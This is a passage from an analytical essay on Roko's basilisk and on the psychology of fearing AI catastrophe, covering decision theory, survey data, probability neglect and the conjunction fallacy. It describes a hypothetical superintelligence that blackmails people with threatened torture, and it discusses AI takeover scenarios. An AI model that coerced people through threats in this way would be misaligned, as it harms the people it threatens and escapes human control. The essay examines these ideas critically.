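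The fourth step is the strangest, because nothing the machine does can cause anything in its own past. Roko relied on a debate about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, each player should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does.

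But suppose you are playing against an exact copy of yourself. The copy will do whatever you do, so you will each get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you don't. Cooperating looks better, although your choice doesn't cause the copy's. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" that recommends cooperation in such cases. Roko noticed that the same reasoning seemed to permit blackmail. If Alice knows exactly how Bob's program works, and the program will harm her unless she leaves it money, she has a reason to pay even if nobody has switched Bob on yet.

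### Why most readers rejected it

LessWrong's commenters mostly rejected the argument at once. Their main objection was that a machine that already exists gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Let *b* be the value to the machine of having come into existence early, and *c* the value it would lose by punishing people. If the threat worked, the machine ends up with *b* − *c* by punishing the remaining offenders and *b* by not punishing them. If the threat failed, it ends up with −*c* by punishing people and 0 by not punishing them. In both cases it does better by punishing no one.

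This settles the matter for anyone who accepts causal decision theory, but many of the people discussing the basilisk didn't. They could reply that the machine chooses a general policy. If a policy of punishing raises the chance of its early creation by *d*, the policy is worth *db* − *c*, which is positive when *b* is large enough.

Yudkowsky's answer, given on Reddit in 2014, amounts to saying that *d* is zero. The best outcome for the machine is that people believe the threat and it never has to carry it out. Bluffing would be useless only if people today understood the machine well enough to tell whether it was bluffing, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough. People will therefore give the same amount whether the machine that eventually exists is sincere or bluffing. *d* is also zero for someone who has firmly decided to ignore all blackmail, since no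 policy of the machine's will change what that person does.

Others pointed out that you could just as easily imagine a rival machine that punishes people for obeying the first one. Roko himself accepted this objection in 2020. The novelist Charles Stross thought it odd to blame individuals for a machine that earlier machines would mostly have designed. He compared this to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him.

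According to LessWrong's wiki, nobody has fully worked out a decision theory that provably resists blackmail. The objections therefore make the basilisk extremely unlikely but don't prove it impossible, and an anxious reader can always notice that it hasn't been ruled out.

### The ban and the publicity

Yudkowsky first responded with an angry comment, partly in capitals, in which he called Roko an idiot. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thoughts could give a machine a motive to follow through. He said he was banning the post to spare people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences that motive, though he doubted anyone knew enough detail for the second danger to arise. He then removed the post and its comments, and left a notice that the original had caused "actual psychological damage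 to at least some readers".

The ban lasted until October 2015, and for much of that time RationalWiki was the main source of information about the argument. In July 2014 the online magazine Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time and described LessWrong's users as "freaked out". The webcomic xkcd mentioned it that November, and in the thread *Todays xkcd* LessWrong members proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money. The basilisk later helped bring Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. Critics of Yudkowsky still use it. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* argues against his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by citing the basilisk as an "unhinged" belief from his website.

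Yudkowsky explained his motives on Reddit in 2014, and LessWrong republished the explanation when it lifted the ban. Roko thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking it, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had been shocked that Roko promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky had always thought Roko's own version was obviously wrong, but he feared that somebody might repair it, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He said his mistake was to shout without making clear that he didn't believe Roko.

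This is consistent with what he wrote in 2010, when he also doubted that the danger was real. But readers at the time could hardly have been expected to understand it that way. He was the site's leading authority on decision theory, and he had said in capitals that a certain thought might be dangerous, then removed the discussion. Someone who trusted him would reasonably have raised their estimate of the danger.

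### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading information, including true information. Instructions for making a nerve agent endanger the public, and a detailed description of an accident may harm a survivor with an anxiety disorder. The word "basilisk" in this sense comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals spray-paint an image that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky compared posting Roko's argument to painting that image on walls.

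The basilisk posed two supposed hazards, punishment by a machine and distress from reading about it. The punishment is possible only if some form of the argument works, but a false argument can give people nightmares as easily as a sound one. So Yudkowsky had a good reason to remove the post even if the chance of punishment was zero. It is sensible for a moderator to take down a post that is making readers ill and has no evident use.

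Yudkowsky made things worse by deleting comments that contained many of the best refutations, which took them away from the people who most needed them. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* adds that the public scolding made little sense. If somebody might have repaired the argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it, and if nobody could, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people caution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had advised in his paper on information hazards that it is often best to carry on as though no hazard existed.

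It is harder to say whether such censorship generally fails. One commenter on the 2015 post pointed out that nobody hears about the cases in which it works, and cited a Reddit technology forum where an automatic filter removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Quietly removing Roko's post in July 2010 and messaging him privately might have worked. But once RationalWiki had published a long article about the idea, anyone who wanted to find it could, and the ban still kept LessWrong's members from answering it on their own site.

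### How many people it frightened

The earliest report of distress is in Roko's discussion thread. He wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had been "severely worried" by the possibility of such punishment, "to the point of having terrible nightmares", and wished to stay anonymous. This person was frightened before Roko posted, so the post can't have been the cause. People at the institute had apparently already been discussing something like the basilisk. A commenter on the 2015 post, who seems to have known the person most upset, described him as a man with very strong emotions who was prone to "anxiety and obsession".

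Yudkowsky's notice about psychological damage gives no number and describes nobody. Writers have quoted it so often that it can seem like several pieces of evidence. Singler (2016), in *Don't Read This Post*, opens a conference abstract with it, and it reappears in The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*

RationalWiki's article says that some people who knew LessWrong's ideas suffered serious distress over the basilisk even when "fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". A June 2014 MetaFilter thread, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, begins with the opening words of that sentence. The article's supporting footnote gives one example from LessWrong and refers to private emails. David Gerard, who started the article, has said that he was getting emails from LessWrong readers who were obsessing over the basilisk although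 they knew it was silly, and who couldn't discuss it on the site. He wrote the article because he couldn't keep answering the emails one at a time, and he says that no more came after it.

Gerard's account is valuable because sufferers contacted him directly and he had no wish to make the argument look respectable. But he didn't say how many wrote, and the emails are private. Although the emails stopped, this doesn't prove that the article cured anyone, because later sufferers could have read it instead of writing to him.

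Roko is the best-documented case, and he didn't entirely dismiss the idea. In December 2010 he wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" and regretted the harm he could do himself in a moment's inattention. He put the probability at about 1 in 500.

The individual cases on record are Roko, one anonymous colleague, one LessWrong user, some commenters who complained that reading the post had put them in danger, and an unknown number of people who sent emails. Nobody has published a medical history for any of them or followed them up.

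The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* provides the only substantial numbers. It covers a survey of LessWrong's past and present readers, which 3,083 people took between 24 March and 1 May. Of the 1,606 who answered a question about whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The organisers also asked about the longest time people had spent worrying about it.

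| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

More people reported spending time worrying (804) than reported any anxiety (331), so some probably counted time they had spent puzzling over the argument. Of the 804, 88% reported an hour or less.

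Only 75 people (5.1% of those who answered) said that Roko's argument was correct, and eight of them had also said that they didn't know what it was. Another 339 thought it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. So at least 18 of the 93 people who had worried for a day or longer, and at least 256 of the 331 who had felt some anxiety, however brief, did not call the argument simply correct.

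These minimums show that the mismatch exists outside anecdotes, but they are uncertain. The respondents chose to take part, and a few people in any online survey give absurd answers for fun, which matters a great deal when only four say they have worried for years. Some people badly hurt by the idea may also have avoided a questionnaire that repeated its name in every question. Still, it is reasonable to think that the basilisk briefly unsettled many of this community's readers and distressed a very small number for a long time.

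### Why it frightened people who rejected it

Some of the fear was probably automatic. A description of endless torture is unpleasant to read even for someone who rejects the reasoning behind it, and an alief, in Gendler's sense, needs no argument. One LessWrong reader compared the basilisk to the sermon on hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The reader had always thought hell absurdly unlikely, yet the sermon disturbed him, and for a while he felt as if it had made hell more probable. This account fits the hundreds of people who worried for a minute better than it fits someone still worrying after a month, when the shock of the image should have faded.

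Residual doubt explains more of the lasting fear. Someone who gives the basilisk a 1 in 500 chance is 99.8% confident that it's false, but still has a reason to be afraid because the harm is so extreme. Roko's regret may have been proportionate to his own estimate. The ban would have increased such doubts by hiding the counterarguments, as would Yudkowsky's 2014 statement that he knew of other obstacles to the argument but wouldn't discuss them. One commenter guessed that fewer than ten people who knew of the basilisk believed in it, but that noticeably more avoided the subject in case it was dangerous, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. A frightened writer on LessWrong later argued against each of the usual objections and decided that the burden of proof lay on those who said he was safe.

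But Gerard's correspondents already knew the idea was silly when they wrote to him, and they still described themselves as obsessing. If doubt alone explained the fear, good refutations should have calmed people roughly in proportion to how much less likely they made the idea seem.

Obsessive worry better describes the people whom the basilisk frightened. In the 2016 survey, people with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were more likely to have felt anxious about it. Autism raised the chance much less, although Slate had quoted a friend's remark that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". More than half of those who reported anxiety said that it was only because they worried about everything. RationalWiki's advice to readers mentions scrupulosity, a form of obsessive worry about having done wrong. Roko's argument closely fits this worry because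 it singles out conscientious donors and implies that giving anything less than everything is not enough.

The argument also makes it harder to settle the fear by checking the facts. Someone who is afraid of flying can look up the accident figures without making a crash more likely. But if the basilisk argument is right, thinking carefully about the threat exposes a person to it, so each attempt to check whether it is real can seem to add to the danger. An obsessive person would have found it very hard to follow Yudkowsky's instruction not to think about it.

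Survey respondents who had worried about the basilisk didn't generally act as if they believed in it. They were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, but their most common donation was $10, whereas someone who accepted the argument would have to give all their disposable income. The survey's organiser suspected that people capable of worrying about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general and donate for that reason.

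On this evidence, automatic fear explains most of the brief cases. Longer-lasting fear probably required an anxious temperament and some remaining doubt about the idea, which the ban on discussion made harder to resolve.

### The comparison with religion

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes as an example of "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. She finds it significant that religious stories and categories reappeared among LessWrong's members, who mostly see religion as a failure of reason.

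The closest parallel is Pascal's wager. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as believers even if they doubt that God exists, because belief requires only a finite sacrifice, while the possible reward or punishment is infinite. The standard reply is that there might be a different god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Roko accepted the equivalent reply about rival machines. RationalWiki's editors also compared the basilisk to the old idea that God will spare people who never heard the true religion but condemn those who heard it and refused. One respondent to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called the basilisk a "Rational Devil" alongside AI's "Rational Messiah".

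The parallels have limits. Roko promised no heaven in exchange for obedience, and he wanted people to prevent the basilisk, not serve it. The comparison also fits some AI scenarios much better than others. The basilisk reads minds, judges the dead and punishes them, but Good's ultraintelligent machine does none of these things, and the machine that uses people for their atoms does so regardless of what they believed. Scholars of religion have extended the comparison to AI more widely, including in the symposium that Geraci and Robinson present in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. A scenario's resemblance to the Last Judgement may be a reason to check whether people find it convincing because it is familiar, but the resemblance doesn't show whether the scenario is false.

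Singler's reading explains the form of the story and perhaps why it spread. It is less helpful in explaining why the story frightened some readers and not others, unless the frightened readers had grown up afraid of hell. A survey could look into that by asking both groups about their upbringing.

### Ziz LaSota

The blogger Ziz LaSota came to believe a version of the argument, unlike the people who suffered from it without believing it. She is the central figure of the group that others call the Zizians, whose members face allegations of violence. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) introduces a long report on them by the journalist Evan Ratliff, who wrote that the more he followed their story, the more it seemed like a basilisk itself. LaSota's belief doesn't show that the argument contributed to the alleged violence. The group held many other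 unusual views, and the survey suggests that nearly everyone who encounters the basilisk does nothing about it.

If people fear the basilisk because they believe in it, a convincing refutation should remove both the belief and the fear. But Gerard's correspondents had accepted the refutation and were still afraid when they wrote to him.

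## Why fear responds weakly to probability

In laboratory experiments using electric shocks, small sums of money and descriptions of cancer, psychologists have found a milder form of the mismatch that troubled Gerard's correspondents. Fear seems to depend a great deal on what an outcome would be like, and much less on how likely it is.

### Two reactions to one risk

In most twentieth-century theories of risky choice, a person may feel fear while deciding, but the fear does not affect the choice. In expected utility theory, the standard one, the person multiplies how good or bad each possible outcome would be by how likely it is, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the best total.

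*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued that people both assess a risk and feel something about it, and that both reactions influence what they do. Their assessment depends mainly on the probability and severity of the outcomes. Their feelings also depend on these, though in a different way, and on things that hardly enter into an assessment, such as how soon the danger will arrive, whether they have been through something similar, their existing mood, and how vividly they can picture the outcome.

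People who raise their estimate of a danger usually become more afraid, and a low mood can also raise the estimate. In an experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of death from causes such as floods and disease than people who read happy ones. Ruth's 1% estimate may be a little higher than it would be if she slept well.

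Feeling can even begin without an assessment. A sudden noise frightens people before they know what made it, and people injected with the drug procaine report panic when there is no threat. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when feeling and assessment conflict, feeling often decides what a person does, as when a driver on ice slams on the brakes instead of steering into the skid.

Some of the evidence comes from people who lack the feeling. Antoine Bechara and colleagues had players draw cards from four decks for pretend money. Two decks paid $100 a card but also contained occasional losses so large that anyone who stuck with those decks lost money overall. The other two paid $50 and were safer. After some practice, healthy players showed a small electrical change in the skin just before they drew from a risky deck. Patients with damage to the front of the brain showed no such change.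 They understood the game and wanted to win, but they soon returned to the risky decks after each loss and often went bankrupt.

Loewenstein and colleagues concede that the brain damage might have caused the bad choices in some way other than through a lack of fear. They also point out that the result depends on the game's design, since fear would have cost the healthy players money if the risky decks had paid better on average. Still, the patients resemble Owen in one respect, because they knew which decks were dangerous but felt no fear when they chose from them.

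### What people would pay to avoid a shock

The most direct tests of how fear responds to probability date from around 1970. Participants sat through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. Their heart rate and skin response rose with the strength of the shock they expected, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear is largely a reaction to a mental image, and the image of a shock is the same at 5% as at 50%.

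Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee, who helped write the paper, found a similar split when they asked people about risky investments. The price participants would pay depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, but the worry they expected to feel while waiting for the result barely did. This is close to Ruth's case, because the same people used the probability in one answer and largely ignored it in the other.

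In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee compared an outcome that arouses emotion with one that mostly doesn't. Participants imagined an experiment with some chance of either a short, painful but harmless shock or a $20 penalty, and stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Each person saw only one probability.

| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at 1% | Median payment at 99% | Increase |
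|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

Someone who weighted outcomes strictly by probability would pay 99 times as much in the second column as in the first. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, multiplies the value of an outcome, *v*, by a weight *w*(*p*) instead of by the probability *p*. If a payment equals *w*(*p*) × *v*, dividing one payment by the other cancels *v*, so *w*(0.99)/*w*(0.01) is 18 for the cash and about 1.4 for the shock. In the original theory, the weight depends only on the probability, so the two ratios should have been equal. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weighting is flatter for outcomes that arouse strong feelings.

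Emotion is only one possible explanation. Anyone can work out that a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth about 20 cents, but a shock has no set dollar value to calculate from. A participant who didn't know that others were given a 99% chance might just have named a modest sum.

The paper's other well-known experiment failed to replicate. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when they had only a 1% chance of winning the prize, 70% did. Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated published experiments, tried this with 7,218 people. This time, 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when the chance was 1%, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, part of an online register of replications, lists this failure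 and no other attempt.

Many Labs 2 tested hope for a kiss, not fear of a shock, so it does not refute the shock figures in the table. But those figures come from the same paper as the kiss finding, and that paper's general claim about emotion is now doubtful. A later experiment does suggest that fear responds weakly to probability. People asked for about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

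*The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, published in 2015, found that probabilities influenced choices about medical treatment less than choices about money. Prospect theory can describe this as a more distorted weighting of probability, in which a rise from 30% to 60% has little effect. A stronger claim is that some people ignore probability altogether and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. If Ruth's fear merely distorts probability, it should ease slightly when her estimate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but if it ignores probability, no estimate above zero will ease it. The countdown studies support the second prediction for bodily alarm, while the rise from $7 to $10 supports the first for what people will pay.

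### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome provokes intense emotion, people focus on the outcome and give too little thought to its likelihood. He was mainly worried that governments may spend heavily on unlikely dangers because voters are frightened of them.

Probability neglect differs from overestimating a danger. A person who can easily recall plane crashes may think they are more common than they are, and accident figures can correct that mistake. Someone who neglects probability may already know the figures but fail to use them. Sunstein admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, but Ruth's case is clear because she states a low estimate and her fear doesn't match it.

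Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He randomly divided them into four groups. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and he also told half the students that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs.

| Risk removed | Plain description, mean (median) | Gruesome description, mean (median) |
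|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein calls this suggestive, but the difference between the two percentages wasn't statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 students. In dollars, the increases were similar, at $123 with the plain description and $108 with the gruesome one. One could just as reasonably conclude that the students did respond to the probability, and that the gruesome description added about $50 or $60 at either level of risk.

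The survey better supports a simpler point, that people respond only weakly to probability. Across all the groups, ten times the risk only about doubled the payment, though that increase was significant. Other experiments Sunstein cites suggest this also happens without much emotion. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Most of us have no feel for such numbers, and an anxious reader may not notice any difference on learning that an estimate of AI risk has fallen from one of them to another.

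Emotion seems to matter in a study by Peter Sandman and colleagues, who compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. People saw the nuclear waste as a much greater threat even when the stated risk was identical. The source of the radiation affected their perception of the threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. Participants could blame someone for the waste but not for the radon. People could also blame someone for an AI takeover, since companies are building the systems on purpose.

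People tend to value eliminating a risk more than a larger reduction that leaves some of it. W. Kip Viscusi and Wesley Magat found that people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the second cut prevents twice as many poisonings. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to be talked out of a fear of AI. No honest expert can tell Ruth that the risk is zero, even if evidence greatly lowers her estimate of it.

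### AI takeover and the features of a dreaded risk

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on a list of qualities, and found groups of qualities whose ratings rose and fell together. One group became known as the dread factor. Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, a course page based on Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, lists nine features of this factor and gives nuclear power as an example of a high-dread risk and X-rays as a low-dread one. Slovic's respondents didn't rate AI takeover, so the answers below are judgements about the scenario.

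| Feature of a dreaded risk | Does AI takeover have it? |
|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | Yes, since loss of control defines the scenario |
| Dreaded | By some people, such as Ruth |
| Fatal | Yes if it ends in extinction, but people could also survive without power |
| Unfairly distributed | Partly. Everyone bears the danger, while a few companies earn most of the profits |
| Catastrophic, killing many at once | Yes in the extinction scenarios |
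| Dangerous to future generations | Yes, since they would never be born or would inherit the loss of control |
| Hard to reduce | Disputed. Developers could slow down, but each fears that its rivals won't |
| Increasing | Probably, as systems become more capable, unless safety research keeps pace |
| Involuntary | Yes. A person can refuse to use a chatbot but can't opt out of extinction |

Slovic's other main factor is how unknown a risk is. Its features are that people can't observe the harm, the victims don't know they are exposed, the effects are delayed, the risk is new, and scientists don't understand it. AI takeover has most of these features too, although its effects might come quickly.

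On this evidence, AI takeover should be among the most frightening risks, yet Rethink Priorities estimated that most American adults worried little about AI from day to day. One reason may be that the dread factor, despite its name, includes dread as only one of its nine features. The others describe the hazard, and a person filling in a questionnaire can calmly agree with all of them.

Experience with useful AI may also calm people. Slovic and others found that people tend to see activities they like as beneficial and safe, and activities they dislike as useless and dangerous. In fact, riskier activities tend to bring larger benefits, because people wouldn't tolerate them otherwise. Someone who likes their chatbot may therefore see less danger in AI generally, including in future systems that have little in common with it.

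### Harms too large or too distant to feel

Owen accepts nearly everything in the table above and still gets more upset about a parking fine. This may be partly due to scope insensitivity, the tendency of feelings to change little when the size of a harm changes a great deal. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguished valuing by calculation from valuing by feeling. People who calculate give steadily more weight to larger numbers, while people who go by feeling respond to whether there is something to care about and hardly at all to how much of it there is. When dots on a page represented endangered pandas, people offered more money to save four than to save one. When photographs replaced the dots, they offered about the same amount for four as for one.

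Feelings can depend on the size of a harm. Participants in the countdown studies reacted more strongly to stronger shocks, and a worse shock is easy to imagine. But it is hard to imagine eight billion deaths as anything different from one million. A person who pictures a ruined city for one million deaths has no larger picture for eight billion.

Scope insensitivity can explain why extinction doesn't upset Owen thousands of times as much as a war, but not why it upsets him less than a fine. Psychological distance explains this better. A harm feels more distant, and usually less alarming, the further away it is in time or place, the less it involves people one knows, and the less certain it is. Owen's fine feels closer than extinction because it is addressed to him and already on his kitchen table.

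Weber (2006), writing about climate change, says that feeling-based judgments of risk work by association and depend on real experience. Someone who falls ill after eating a food, for example, comes to dislike it without any reasoning. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so Owen has only arguments to go on. Research on insurance supports Weber's account. People who have been in a flood or an earthquake, or who know somebody who has, are much more likely to insure against one. Loewenstein and colleagues report that this remains true even after researchers account for how likely people think the next disaster is. If two neighbours give the same probability of a flood, the one who has been through a flood is more likely to buy insurance.

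If Owen is like these neighbours, an AI system escaping its operators for an afternoon might frighten him more than a year of reading, even if he had fully expected such minor accidents and so learned nothing from this one.

Polls and experiments on AI are consistent with psychological distance but don't prove it. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants in the United States and Britain, over 10,000 in all, were more concerned about immediate problems such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which extinction ranked last, had a similar result. But people may think job losses are more likely. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare concern about the two harms among people who give them the same probability.

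People with very low estimates may also feel nothing because they treat the risk as zero. Sunstein describes experiments in which people faced with a small risk either did this and refused to pay for insurance, or paid far more than the expected loss. Treating a tiny risk as zero can be a sensible way for one person to save effort, but a government can't do the same, because a 1 in 500,000 chance of death for each of 200 million people means about 400 deaths.

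Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, thinks the tendencies that cause overreaction can also correct neglect, because people protect themselves better when reminded of cases that went wrong. No such cases exist for human extinction. Anyone who wants Owen to feel his 30% has to use lesser accidents or invented stories, and then has to worry about how the same story will affect Ruth.

### When a small probability deserves strong concern

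Sunstein's critics can reply that people who worry a great deal about a 1% chance of extinction may be weighing the probability correctly and multiplying it by an enormous loss. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the outcome and *L* is the number of deaths if it happens. In the table, *L* is 8 billion, the number of people now alive, and a hypothetical $10 billion programme cuts the risk by a tenth of its size.

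| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths the programme prevents | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 80,000 | $125,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million | $125 |

American regulators will commonly spend about $10 million to prevent one death, so by their standard the programme would be a bargain even at 0.01%. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can save a life for several thousand dollars. Someone with limited money should therefore prefer the nets at 0.01% and the programme at 1% or above. The size of the reduction in risk matters as much as the probability. If $10 billion removed only a ten-thousandth of a 10% risk, each death prevented would cost $125,000 again. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose absence many philosophers consider the worst part of extinction.

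The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a low probability is enough to make strong concern foolish, but it doesn't justify neglecting probability. Someone who neglects probability would be about as concerned at 0.01% as at 10%, even though those rows differ by almost 800 million expected deaths. Ignoring such a difference in probability is a more serious mistake when the stakes are larger.

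It is sometimes reasonable to respond the same way to different probabilities. A researcher who already devotes her whole career to the problem when she puts the risk at 1% can't do more if her estimate rises to 10%. Sunstein also allows that planning for the worst case may make sense when nobody can assign a probability at all. Experts' estimates of AI risk vary so widely that this advice is appealing, but it gives no guidance when every choice has a terrible worst case. I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and if there is any chance he was right, refusing to build one could also end in extinction.

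None of this determines how afraid anyone should be. The expected loss at a 10% probability is a thousand times the loss at 0.01%, and a person's fear can't grow a thousandfold, though a budget can. Fear also doesn't respond to totals. Suppose a disease will certainly kill 800,000 people in one country, while in another world 8 billion people face a 0.01% chance of extinction. The expected deaths are equal, but in the first case hundreds of thousands of families will lose somebody, and in the second there is a 99.99% chance that nothing will happen to anyone. It would be strange to say both populations should feel the same dread.

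At Ruth's estimate of 1%, most of the 80 million expected deaths would be of strangers. Those deaths matter to how she should vote and what she should give to, but they don't add to the 1% risk her own children face. She could rank AI above every other cause she supports and still sleep well, just as an official in charge of flood defences can take floods very seriously without fearing them every night.

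### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by stakes leads to trouble when the stakes can grow without limit. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 as "Pascal's mugging", which needs only large finite stakes, unlike the infinite reward in Pascal's wager. Bostrom later wrote a version in which the mugger robs Pascal himself. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magical powers to kill an immense number of people. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10^15. He then claims that he will kill 10^20 people. The expected loss from refusing is now 10^20 × 10^−15, or 100,000 deaths, so giving him five dollars seems well worth it. Lowering your estimate doesn't help, because he can always name a larger number.

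Almost everyone agrees that you should keep your money, but not about why. One answer is that threatening ten times as many people makes the threat at least ten times less likely to be true, so the expected loss stops growing. This seems right when a man in the street makes the threat, but it is hard to show that the probability must always fall that fast. Another answer is that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, which means accepting that beyond some point further deaths hardly matter.

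A simpler policy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but the result then depends on how the risk is divided up. In a study Sunstein reports, 90% of people who were told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Someone who takes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, with a total chance of death of about 1%. A risk can therefore be below the threshold for each trip but well above it over a lifetime.

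People buy insurance and wear seat belts against risks smaller than 1%, so critics who dismiss all concern about AI extinction as a Pascal's mugging are wrong if the probability is 1% or 10%. The charge fits much better when someone says the risk would deserve priority even at one in a trillion. At that probability, the expected loss among people now alive is 0.008 deaths, so the speaker has to count people who don't yet exist to make it large. If there could be 10^16 of them, the expected loss becomes 10,000 lives, and a listener who doubts the conclusion has the same three possible answers as the man who was asked for five dollars.

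## How detail and story make a future seem likelier

A risk of one in ten calls for a very different response than a risk of one in a trillion, but few people can work out for themselves which is closer to the truth for AI. Many first learn about the risk from a story in which the catastrophe happens. Such a story needs details, and each one makes it less likely that events will unfold exactly as told, but readers often find the detailed version easier to believe.

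### The conjunction rule

Suppose A is the claim that an AI system takes over by 2035, and B is the claim that foreign spies steal the system first. The probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. That factor can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If the chance of a takeover is 10%, and spies would steal the system first in a fifth of such cases, the chance of a takeover that follows a theft is 2%.

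It is a basic rule of probability that two things can't be more likely together than either one is alone, but people break it easily. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

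In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman also reported a test of scenarios about the future. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Each group saw only one version of an event, as Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The table gives geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.

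| Outcome (who estimated it) | Outcome alone | Added cause | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |

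Adding a cause raised the estimate every time, and more than tripled it for the diplomatic crisis. Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen. A suspension of relations seems quite likely after an invasion, and that impression raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

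A study by Tversky and Kahneman supports this explanation. They asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the same mistake when the man over 55 was someone else in the survey. An extra detail has much more influence when it seems to explain the rest.

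### Criticisms of the experiments

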